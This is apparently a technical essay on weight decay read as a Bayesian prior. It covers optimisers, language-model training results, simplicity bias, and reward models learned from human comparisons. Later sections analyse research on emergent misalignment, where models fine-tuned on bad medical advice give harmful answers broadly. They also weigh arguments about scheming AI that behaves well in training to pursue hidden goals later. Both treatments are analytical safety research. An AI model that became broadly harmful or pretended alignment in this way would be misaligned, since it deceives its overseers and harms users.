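Weight decay still improves many networks in which a prior on the weights cannot affect the function. As the scale-invariance argument showed, rescaling the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters. Their length determines how fast training can change that direction. If a weight vector u is ten times longer, its gradient is ten times smaller, and a movement of any given size turns it by a tenth as much. With learning rate γ, the effective step size is therefore proportional to

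γ / ‖u‖²

With a learning rate of 0.1, the effective step is 0.1 for a vector u of length 1 and 0.001 for one of length 10. The gradient is at right angles to u because moving along u does not change the loss, so each gradient step makes u slightly longer. Without weight decay, u keeps growing and the effective step keeps shrinking.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether this accounts for the benefit of decay in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. Decay raised the accuracy of ResNet32, an image classifier, from 73.6% to 77.7% on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100. Without decay, the effective step size fell tenfold during the first 50 passes through the data. Applying decay only to the final layer, the one layer without normalisation, made little difference. The researchers then trained a network without decay but, after each pass, rescaled the weights of every normalised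 layer to the length they had in the decayed network. This rescaling does not itself change the network's predictions, but it recovered almost all of the benefit. Adding decay to the final layer recovered the rest.

A short calculation gives the length at which u settles. Let λ be the decay coefficient and G the size of the gradient when u has length 1. Each decay step removes about 2γλ‖u‖² from the squared length, and each gradient step adds γ²G²/‖u‖². The two balance when the effective step size is

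√(2γλ) / G

If G stays roughly constant, quadrupling either the decay coefficient or the learning rate doubles the effective step size. A prior belief about the weights should not depend on the learning rate, which describes only how training proceeds.

### Decay outside the gradient

Engineers train most language models with AdamW or, increasingly since 2025, with an optimiser called Muon. Both shrink the weights in a separate step. For a single weight w, AdamW's update is approximately

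w ← w − γm/√v − γλw

where m is a running average of the gradient and √v an estimate of its typical size. If the engineer instead adds an L2 penalty to the loss and uses ordinary Adam, the optimiser divides the penalty's slope by √v as well.

If λ is 0.001 and two weights equal to 1 have gradients with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1, Adam with the penalty in the loss shrinks the first weight by 0.0001γ per step and the second by 0.01γ. AdamW shrinks both by 0.001γ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that decoupled decay, as in AdamW, consistently gave better accuracy than an L2 penalty wherever the two differ.

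AdamW's decay corresponds to a quadratic penalty on each weight, with a strength proportional to √v. A weight stops drifting when m + λ√v × w = 0, which is the condition for a minimum of the loss plus ½λ√v × w². In the example, the first weight's penalty is 100 times stronger than the second's, which corresponds to a prior ten times narrower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this penalty for a general class of optimisers and note that it is only approximate, because quantities such as v keep changing during training.

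This penalty is not a prior in the strict sense, because v depends on the training data. The penalty also depends on the batch size. When noise dominates the gradients, increasing the batch size 100-fold makes √v about ten times smaller, which weakens the penalty by the same factor at the same λ.

Without gradient noise, the implied constraint instead resembles a uniform prior between −1/λ and 1/λ. The ratio m/√v is then close to 1 or −1, so each update moves the weight by γ, whatever the size of the gradient. Decay can balance a full-sized update only at |w| = 1/λ, so the weight cannot settle outside that range. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the loss is ½(w − z)². For z = 3, an L2 penalty of the same strength gives 2.73, while these fixed-size updates end at 3, apart from small oscillations. For z = 20, the L2 penalty gives 18.2, while the fixed-size updates stop at 10.

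Muon updates a whole matrix at once and sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to 1. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proves for a quadratic loss that constant decay then keeps the largest singular value of the weight matrix at or below 1/λ in the long run. If the minimum of the loss lies beyond that bound, training cannot settle there. The same coefficient therefore sets different limits under the two optimisers. With λ = 0.1, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 0.1 in every entry is far inside the limit of 10 on single weights, but its one nonzero singular value is 100, ten times Muon's limit. In practice, Muon's updates include a factor that grows with the size of the matrix, which raises the limit. With the factor Apte uses, the limit for a matrix of width 1,024 is 64.

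Apte also tested whether decay needs to persist throughout training. He multiplied the usual decay by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, so that decay faded as the learning rate fell. With this change, a language model with 932 million weights reached the standard run's best loss on held-out text in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used a coefficient of 0.1, so the faster one also had less decay in total, which may explain part of the gain. If decay served as a prior on the final weights, one would expect fading it out to hurt performance.

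### Evidence from language-model training

Recent experiments disagree about whether weight decay helps a language model during pretraining, its initial training on general text. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of model with and without decay: ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token (word fragment), and diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order. Each model had a billion weights and was trained on 96 billion tokens. When no training text was repeated, neither kind benefited from decay, and both converged faster without it.

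Ni and colleagues then trained on one billion tokens repeated 96 times, which kept the total amount of training the same. Removing decay now made the autoregressive models much worse. The diffusion models got only slightly worse, perhaps because hiding different tokens on each pass acts as data augmentation. They recommend keeping some decay even in a single pass, because the weights otherwise grow large enough to risk rounding errors in the low-precision number format used in training.

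Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the coefficient instead of only switching decay on or off. They pretrained models with AdamW and measured validation loss. They then fine-tuned each one, meaning that they trained it further on specific tasks. The table gives the best coefficient they found for each purpose, using the average over six reasoning data sets for the fine-tuned models:

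| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The default weight decay coefficient is usually 0.1. At 20 tokens per weight, stronger decay lowered the pretraining loss. This seems to conflict with the result from Ni and colleagues, but their single-pass models saw 96 tokens per weight. Han and colleagues found that longer training favours weaker decay, and that coefficients below 0.1 barely affected the loss. The two papers may therefore describe different parts of the same curve, though they used different data and settings.

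The last column has no counterpart in Ni's experiments. The OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per weight had a higher pretraining loss with a weight decay coefficient of 0.3 than with 0.1, but it did better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that decay preserves a model's plasticity, meaning its ability to learn from further training, by making its representations easier to separate with a linear rule, regularising the attention matrices and reducing overfitting. Their largest model had 4 billion weights, so the best coefficients for much larger models remain uncertain.

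### Stability and loss spikes

Engineers often say that weight decay makes training more stable. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) examined this claim in small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, exceeds 2 divided by the step size. During training, sharpness usually rises to this limit and then hovers around it. An L2 penalty with coefficient 0.02 adds 0.02 to the curvature in every direction. With a step size of 0.02, the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should settle at 99.98 instead of 100.

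In experiments by Saether and colleagues, the sharpness of fully connected networks trained with weight decay settled at about 80, below the expected limit. Convolutional networks stayed close to the limit, but decay damped the oscillations around it. Decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both types. Saether and colleagues attribute the drop to 80 to an interaction between decay and the direction in which sharpness increases, and they stress that training still happens at the edge of instability. They used plain gradient descent, under which decay is exactly an L2 penalty. So even where the match with a Gaussian prior holds, decay can change the path of training in ways that the prior does not describe.

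Li and colleagues seem to report the opposite effect, since their experiments linked strong decay to spikes in the training loss. Their explanation depends on normalisation layers, because shrinking the weights before such a layer increases the curvature. They calculated a critical length for these weights, √(γρ/2), where ρ is the curvature along the gradient when the weights have length 1. In small networks with normalisation, pronounced spikes coincided with the weights staying below this length. Normalisation probably explains much of the difference between the two papers, since Li's networks without it had no such spikes.

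Li's transformer, with 187 million weights, had the most spikes in training loss at a weight decay coefficient of 1. Among Han's models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, those that used the same coefficient did best after fine-tuning. But Li's transformer trained on 100 billion tokens, about 535 per weight, and weaker decay worked better in Han's longer runs. A loss spike does not necessarily mean that the final model is worse.

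### Which effects a prior predicts

If weight decay acts as a prior, it should matter most where the data leave the weights undetermined. The contrast Ni and colleagues found between new and repeated text fits this prediction. Repeating a billion tokens 96 times adds no new evidence about the weights, so a prior can still influence them much more than it could after training on 96 billion different tokens.

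Treating weight decay as a prior also lets us predict how the best coefficient should change with longer training. When the loss is averaged over the data, keeping the same prior means lowering the coefficient as the data grow, so going from 20 to 140 tokens per weight should reduce the best coefficient sevenfold. For the OLMo-2 model, the best value for pretraining loss fell from 0.6 to 0.1, close to the predicted 0.086. But the longer runs compared only a few widely spaced values, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction fails when the model grows along with the data. When Llama-2 went from 1 billion to 4 billion weights, with four times as many tokens, the best coefficient doubled, whereas a fixed prior on each weight would require it to fall to a quarter.

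Another account predicts the same sevenfold drop without treating weight decay as a prior. Wang and Aitchison, whose work Han and colleagues cite, treat AdamW's weights as a moving average of recent updates. Each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ, so each update's contribution fades over roughly 1/(γλ) steps. If the best averaging period is a fixed fraction of the training run, the best coefficient for a run with seven times as many steps is one-seventh as large.

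Doubling the learning rate could distinguish the two accounts. The best decay coefficient should halve if averaging is what matters. If AdamW's decay works mainly through the quadratic penalty derived above, the best coefficient should barely change, because the learning rate cancels out of the balance between gradient and decay.

Interpreting weight decay as a prior does not predict the benefit that Zhang, Wang and colleagues reproduced by rescaling normalised layers, because changing the length of those layers' weights does not change the function the network computes. It also does not predict loss spikes or the drop in sharpness, since a posterior describes which weights are plausible, not how an optimiser reaches them. Plasticity is less clear. A prior could favour weights that happen to adapt well, but a Gaussian centred on zero contains no information about later training, and Han and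 colleagues discovered the effect only by fine-tuning the models.

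## Whether a penalty can select the intended behaviour

Weight decay can change which solution a network learns, but its coefficient contains no information about what the engineers want the network to do. This matters when two solutions fit the training data equally well and only one does what the engineers intended. The other may follow a proxy, a quantity that matches the intended one throughout the training data but not everywhere else. Weight decay favours the solution with the lower L2 penalty, which could be either one.

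Suppose a model scores how ill patients are, and the correct score is 4x₁, where x₁ is a blood measurement. The model also receives x₂, the number of tests the doctor ordered. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, and in the training data x₂ always equals 2x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 then fit perfectly. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which is 16 for the intended solution (4, 0) and 4 for the proxy solution (0, 2), which uses only the number of tests. A weak L2 penalty selects (0.8, 1.6), which takes four-fifths of each score from the number of tests. For a new patient who has had no tests, the model gives 0.8x₁, a fifth of the correct score. An L1 penalty selects (0, 2) and gives that patient a score of zero.

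If the hospital counts tests in batches of four instead, x₂ becomes x₁/2. The L2 penalty then selects the weights (3.2, 1.6), and the untested patient gets four-fifths of the correct score. If the engineers rescale both inputs to have the same spread, as is common, the patient gets half. The model's behaviour changes with the units, although the engineers wanted the same behaviour each time.

Penalties would favour good behaviour in general if they favoured simple functions and the intended behaviour were usually simpler than the alternatives. Both conditions hold in some settings, but experiments have shown others where each one fails.

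### Memorised answers and general rules

Some of the best evidence that penalties favour simple functions comes from grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2021. A network first memorises its training examples, answering all of them correctly while failing on new ones. After much more training, it starts to answer new ones correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this change to competition inside the network between a mechanism that stores the training answers and one that computes a general rule.

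A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Even at perfect training accuracy, raising the logits of the correct answers still lowers the cross-entropy loss, so minimising that loss increases the weights while weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Suppose the rule needs a norm of 20 to give correct answers a logit of 10, and memorising needs a norm of 30. If the penalty is α/2 times the squared norm, it is 200α for the rule and 450α for memorising. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the penalised loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers. Accuracy on new examples improves late because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises.

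Whether the penalty favours a rule or memorisation depends on the amount of data. A rule for addition needs the same weights however many sums the training set contains, but each memorised answer adds to the squared norm. Suppose the rule has a squared norm of 400 and each memorised example adds 0.3. Memorising 500 examples takes a squared norm of 150, so the penalty favours memorising. Memorising 3,000 takes 900, so the penalty favours the rule. The two are equal at about 1,333 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the critical size should not depend on the strength of the decay.

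They tested these predictions mainly on one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. To measure memorisation alone, they also trained networks on random labels. The parameter norm that these networks needed to produce a given logit rose with the size of the training set, but it stayed constant in networks that had learned the rule.

Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned the rule from the full data set and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from near-perfect to near zero. Changing the decay strength barely changed the results. They call this ungrokking. The rule still fitted every example in the smaller set, but the networks lost it because memorising so few answers required smaller weights than the rule did.

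Their explanation is incomplete, as they acknowledge, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar effect. Efficiency also varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that had learned the rule. Addition is unusual in having one efficient rule that is learned slowly and one inefficient alternative that is learned quickly, with nothing in between.

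The experiments also do not show whether a network will learn the intended rule or a proxy, since a proxy is itself a rule. The number of tests predicts illness equally well for the first hundred patients and the next million, as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. A network that relies on this number has no exceptions to memorise, so more data of the same kind will not make the proxy less efficient.

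### Small weights and short formulas

For one type of network, the link between small weights and simple functions is exact. Mingard (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies two-layer networks with true-or-false inputs and first-layer weights limited to −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one combination of conditions, such as "x₁ is true and x₃ is false". The output is true if at least one combination holds, and a single switch can reverse all the outputs.

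Such a network is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, a list of "and" clauses joined by "or". Each nonzero first-layer weight is one condition in the formula, so the smallest sum of squared first-layer weights for a function is the number of conditions in its shortest formula. Because the weights are −1, 0 or 1, the sum of squares, the sum of absolute values and the number of nonzero weights are equal, so the result is the same for an L2 penalty as for one that favours sparsity.

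Mingard trained these networks on parity, which is true when an odd number of the chosen inputs are true. The shortest formula for the parity of k inputs has k × 2^(k−1) conditions, which is 1 for one input, 32 for four and 448 for seven. The networks had seven inputs, which allow 128 combinations, and were trained on 16 to 96 of them. Weight decay greatly improved accuracy on the remaining combinations for parities of up to four inputs. For the four-input parity, a network found the shortest formula exactly. Decay gave no significant advantage on the most complex parities, and for the seven-input parity, more training data lowered accuracy on the remaining combinations.

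A weight penalty can favour the wrong function even when the correct one also fits the training data. Suppose a lamp should light when exactly one of two switches is up, and the training data cover every combination except both up. The correct formula, "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁", has four conditions. The formula "x₁ or x₂" also fits the data and has only two, so the network with the smallest weights wrongly lights the lamp when both switches are up. The smallest-weight network also gets seven-input parity wrong, even with 127 of the 128 combinations in the training set. Parity needs 448 conditions, but a formula that is wrong only on the missing combination needs at most 441.

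Mingard also estimates that decay of strength λ multiplies the probability of a function whose shortest formula has K conditions by about e^(−λK). For λ = 0.1, this reduces the probability of four-input parity relative to that of a function with one condition by a factor of about 22. The estimate assumes that the smallest network for each function accounts for most of that function's probability. This is doubtful when decay is weak, because redundant clauses give every function far more large networks than small ones.

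The exact result covers only these restricted networks. Ordinary networks with continuous weights learned the larger parities more easily, and Mingard concludes that no single ranking of functions by complexity holds for all learning systems. The bias towards simple functions can also depend on the scale of the weights. Mingard sampled the weights of ten-layer tanh networks from a Gaussian and measured simplicity by how well the table of outputs compresses. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 8 weakened the bias, but the same increase barely changed it in networks with ReLU units.

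After training on 64 of the 128 combinations, the tanh networks that started with a standard deviation of 1 did much better on simple target functions than those that started with 8. But the function they reached most often was typically simpler than the target. A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple enough, and it can lead to a function that is too simple.

### When the proxy is simpler

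Shortcut learning is a network's reliance on a feature that works in training but fails elsewhere. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them if every cow in its training photographs stands in a field. The underlying problem is underspecification, which means that the data and the training method leave open several solutions that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Testing the classifier on more photographs of cows in fields would not show which solution it had learned.

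Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Going right is probably the simpler rule, since it does not require recognising a coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek it. A commenter cited the experiment in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Belrose and Pope (2024), because the problem was so easy to fix.

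Many rules would also have fitted the altered episodes, such as going to the coin only in positions the agent had already seen. As the commenter points out, those rules seem more complicated than looking for the coin. A bias towards simplicity would therefore lead to the proxy in the original game and to the intended behaviour in the altered one. The new episodes ruled out the proxy, which was the only simpler rule that had fitted the data, without making the intended rule any simpler.

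Belrose and Pope discuss a biological version of the problem, due to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If most small dark dots are flies, a frog that snaps at such dots catches as many flies as one that snaps at flies. Fodor asked which of the two the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution and training need only produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet. This standard is reasonable for a frog in its usual pond, but applying it to a model requires knowing which situations are likely, and proxies do harm in the situations that the engineers did not expect.

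### A generally harmful model with smaller weights

In language models, researchers have measured a case, called emergent misalignment, in which the worse of two solutions also has the smaller norm. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it behave harmfully in many others. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the first results were published had not expected it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 questions from outside those domains, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

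Soligo and Turner (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why fine-tuning leads to the general solution when a narrow one would also fit. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad medical advice and misaligned answers to questions on unrelated subjects. They next tried to train a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not prevent general misalignment even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with a smaller share the model learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well.

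An additional penalty worked. Soligo and Turner collected good and bad advice in domains other than medicine and penalised any change in the model's predictions on it. They measured this change by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
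| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

The researchers then compared the weights of the narrow and general solutions. They used three kinds of small addition to the model: a single vector added to its internal activity at one layer, and two sizes of LoRA adapter, which changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. They scaled each trained addition up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. When they added random noise to the weights, the narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three cases.

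If the added weights are all zero, the chat model is unchanged, so an L2 penalty on them corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the chat model. Under this prior, a solution is "simple" if it is a small change from what the model already represents. By that measure, giving harmful advice about everything is simpler than giving it about medicine alone. The noise test suggests that the full posterior also favours the general behaviour, because a solution whose loss rises slowly in every direction tends to have more posterior probability around it.

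These measurements do not show that weight decay causes emergent misalignment. The general solution fit the data better, so the loss alone would favour it. When Soligo and Turner removed the KL penalty from narrowly misaligned models and continued training, the models became generally misaligned. The narrow solution was therefore not stable without the KL penalty, but the general solution's lower loss could explain the change without any preference for small weights. A stronger weight penalty would still be a poor remedy, since it would favour the solution that is already easier to reach.

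Surprisingly, a generally harmful model gives bad medical advice more reliably than one trained to do only that. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Such failures raise cross-entropy loss sharply. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. If the narrow model gives it 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.001 otherwise, its average probability is higher, at about 0.81, but so is its average loss, at 0.79. Another commenter doubts this explanation, because language models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation, and they leave open why pretrained models represent misalignment so efficiently.

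### Simplicity and hidden goals

The most disputed use of simplicity arguments concerns models that might behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider trained models that search for actions that score well on some internal objective. If that objective differs from the one the engineers specified, a sufficiently capable model could learn to act as if it were aligned, and its behaviour in training would look the same as that of a model with the intended goal.

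Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the arguments for expecting such models, which he calls schemers. The counting argument is that more of the possible models are schemers, because almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well during training, whereas a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. A related argument is that training can settle on a very simple goal for a schemer, since almost any goal will do, while the intended goal may take more to specify. Carlsmith thinks discussions of simplicity in this context are often too vague. He relies more on a looser version of the counting argument, which is only that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to exclude it.

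Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take a network trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. A function that fits those examples could give any of 19,999 sums as the answer to each of the other problems. Almost every such function is wrong on nearly all of them, yet networks do learn to add. Counting functions is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find. Belrose and Pope also construct a parody of the simplicity argument, in which an overfitted network is "simpler" because it can output a constant on everything outside the training set.

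Critics of the essay answer that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. More settings produce a simple function than a complex one, so this way of counting correctly predicts generalisation. The critics also argue that scheming differs from overfitting. A network that overfits has to store the training answers, and Varma and colleagues found that the weight norm this requires grows with the amount of data. A schemer would instead work out what the engineers wanted each time, using the same abilities as a well-intentioned model, so more training data would not make scheming less efficient. On this point the critics have the better argument, since the failure of the parody is weak evidence about schemers.

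But the critics have not shown that schemers have smaller weights. Suppose two models share all their abilities, including long-term planning, and write R for the squared norm that each extra component needs. If these norms roughly add up, a weight penalty favours the schemer only when

R(simple goal) + R(reasoning that leads it to pretend) < R(intended goal)

The simplicity argument compares the two goals, whereas Belrose and Pope focus on what pretending would require of the network. They argue that scheming needs chains of reasoning that would be hard to implement in deep networks, which behave like collections of shallower ones. They also note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could succeed. They put the probability that scheming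 emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The best reply to this is that although deception takes more computation than honesty, the difference might matter very little for the very capable models in question. These models would already have learned to plan and to model other people's intentions, so pretending might take little additional reasoning. However, the intended goal could also incur only a small penalty if pretraining has already given the model a good representation of helpfulness, just as it seems to have given models an efficient representation of misalignment.

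Emergent misalignment offers limited evidence here. Soligo and Turner found that misbehaving everywhere took less weight than misbehaving under one condition, and a schemer's misbehaviour is conditional. But their narrow model learned its condition from examples, while a schemer would use its goal to work out when to misbehave. Neither Carlsmith's argument nor Belrose and Pope's reply measures any term in the inequality, so their evidence does not support a probability as low as 0.1%. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), counting arguments hold only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Measuring what training favours could provide such a reason or show that there is none.

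### Penalising a quantity that separates the solutions

A penalty can select the intended behaviour if the penalised quantity is lower for the intended solution than for competing solutions. In the hospital example, an engineer who suspects the number of tests is a proxy can penalise its weight more heavily. With the penalty w₁² + 100w₂², the best fit is about (3.85, 0.08), and a patient who has had no tests gets 96% of the correct score. This works only if the engineer is right about which input is the proxy. If the engineer puts the factor of 100 on the blood measurement instead, the same patient gets about 0.25% of the correct score.

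Soligo and Turner's KL penalty worked because they applied it to questions outside medicine, where the general and narrow solutions gave different answers. On those questions the penalty was large for the general solution and small for the narrow one, even though the narrow one had the larger weight norm. A KL penalty on medical questions alone would have been less direct, because both solutions had to change the model's answers to those questions. The researchers therefore had to know where the unwanted behaviour would appear and collect examples from those domains.

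New data can also change which solution has the smaller norm. Suppose a proxy rule has a squared norm of 100, the intended rule has 160, and memorising each exception to the proxy adds 0.3. A weight penalty favours the proxy if the training data contain no exceptions, but favours the intended rule if they contain more than 200. The altered coin episodes may have worked partly in this way, but checking this would require comparing the norms of the two solutions.

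To make such a comparison, engineers can train each solution deliberately, as Soligo and Turner did, and compare the penalised quantity at the same training loss. They also need to test the final model on inputs where the two solutions disagree. This test can still miss a solution that the penalty has weakened but not removed. With a smaller KL coefficient, some of Soligo and Turner's models seemed at first to give no misaligned answers to general questions, but the misaligned answers returned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights.

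## Priors in reward models learned from human comparisons

A reward model scores answers, but nobody knows the correct scores, so engineers collect comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then fit the model so that its scores make these choices probable. This fit uses a likelihood, and any penalty the engineers add acts as a prior. The prior affects preference in the second of the three senses, what a reward model scores highly.

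### From choices to scores

The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden strength for each item: the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

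Here σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. The polite refusal in the earlier example, which scored 2.1, should therefore be chosen over the curt one, which scored 0.7, about 80% of the time.

The loss for one comparison is the negative log of this probability, ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the other. A penalty on d can therefore be read directly as a prior. So can a penalty on the weights θ of a linear reward model, which gives an answer with features z the score θ · z. In that model, d is θ · (z_A − z_B) and the loss is convex, so training can find the minimum. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation η, d has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation η‖z_A − z_B‖, so under this prior answers with similar features are likely to get similar scores.

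*RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, and it treats an L2 penalty as a Gaussian prior. Because its formula averages the loss over the training comparisons rather than summing it, the implied prior is narrower than the stated one. With 62,000 comparisons and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the implied prior has a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of the stated 10.

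### When everyone agrees

Suppose n people compare A with B and all choose A. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss is n ln(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as d grows. Without a penalty, the estimate of d is infinite even for n = 1, and the model assigns probability 1 to the next person choosing A.

A standard Gaussian prior on d adds ½d² to the loss, which is then smallest when d(1 + e^d) = n. A Laplace prior of scale 1 adds |d| instead, and the loss is then smallest at d = ln(n − 1) for n above 2 and at d = 0 otherwise.

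| People, all choosing A | d, Gaussian prior | Predicted chance of A | d, Laplace prior | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 66% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 84% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 100 | 3.36 | 97% | 4.60 | 99% |

When the minimum is at a nonzero d, the predicted chance of B equals the slope of the penalty divided by n. The Laplace penalty has a slope of 1, so the model gives B a chance of 1/n, as an unpenalised model would if one of the n people had chosen B. The Gaussian penalty has a slope of d, so it resists small differences less than the Laplace penalty does and large ones more. Its estimate of d is therefore larger than the Laplace estimate up to n = 3 and smaller from n = 4. The Laplace estimate is zero at n = 1 and n = 2, as in soft thresholding, because each choice pulls with a strength of ½ at d = 0 and more than two choices are needed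 to overcome the penalty's slope of 1.

After one choice, the MAP estimate under the Laplace prior gives a 50% chance that the next person chooses A, while averaging over the posterior gives 61%.

Unanimous choices give only a rough lower limit on the difference in reward, however many there are. A hundred of them make a small difference implausible, but they are almost equally probable whether the difference is 10 or 20. The prior determines how far above the limit the estimate goes.

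### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding the same number to the scores of two answers doesn't change their difference, so scores of 2.1 and 0.7 predict the same choices as 102.1 and 100.7. Comparisons between answers to one prompt therefore cannot determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. The level matters if engineers compare scores across prompts, for instance to discard every answer below a threshold. A Gaussian prior centred on zero for each score would shift the pair to 0.7 and −0.7, but two good answers to one prompt could then get the same scores as two bad answers to another.

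The free constant also distorts estimates of uncertainty, which are commonly made by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores vary. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, both put the first answer ahead by 1, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score across the two models is about 7.1. *RewardUQ* therefore describes a penalty on the square of the sum of each compared pair's scores, which pulls both models' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5.

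Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. They studied agents that act over many steps, with a reward for each step and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less. Suppose people compare complete sequences of steps. One can then change each step's reward by

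γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for any function Φ that has the same value k at every starting state. In the discounted total, the terms cancel between neighbouring steps and leave −k. The individual rewards change, but every total shifts equally, so no comparison reveals the change. One constant covers the whole problem because people may compare sequences with different starting states. When they compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant.

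Noise in people's choices helps show how far apart two answers' scores are. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A's score is 1 higher than B's. If they always choose the better answer, doubling every score predicts the same choices, so the data determine only the order of the scores. The unanimous example resembles this second case, which is why the size of the difference had to come from the prior. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring these sizes from noise depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

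Comparisons also don't determine the scores of answers unlike any that people compared. If a linear reward model has a feature for threats but no answer in the data contains one, the comparison loss does not depend on that feature's weight, and an L1 or L2 penalty sets it to zero. Because of the prior, threats then have no effect on the score, even though no labeller was indifferent to them. Skalse and colleagues note that when an agent's reward function is used in states very different from those in training, it will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

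### The base model's influence

Engineers usually build neural reward models from pretrained language models, whose existing associations can fill such gaps. Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of open models (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). They used each reward model to score possible one-word answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words showed the same split.

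They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training, much as a prior's influence fades as data accumulates. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Most of it closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but a reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after that many.

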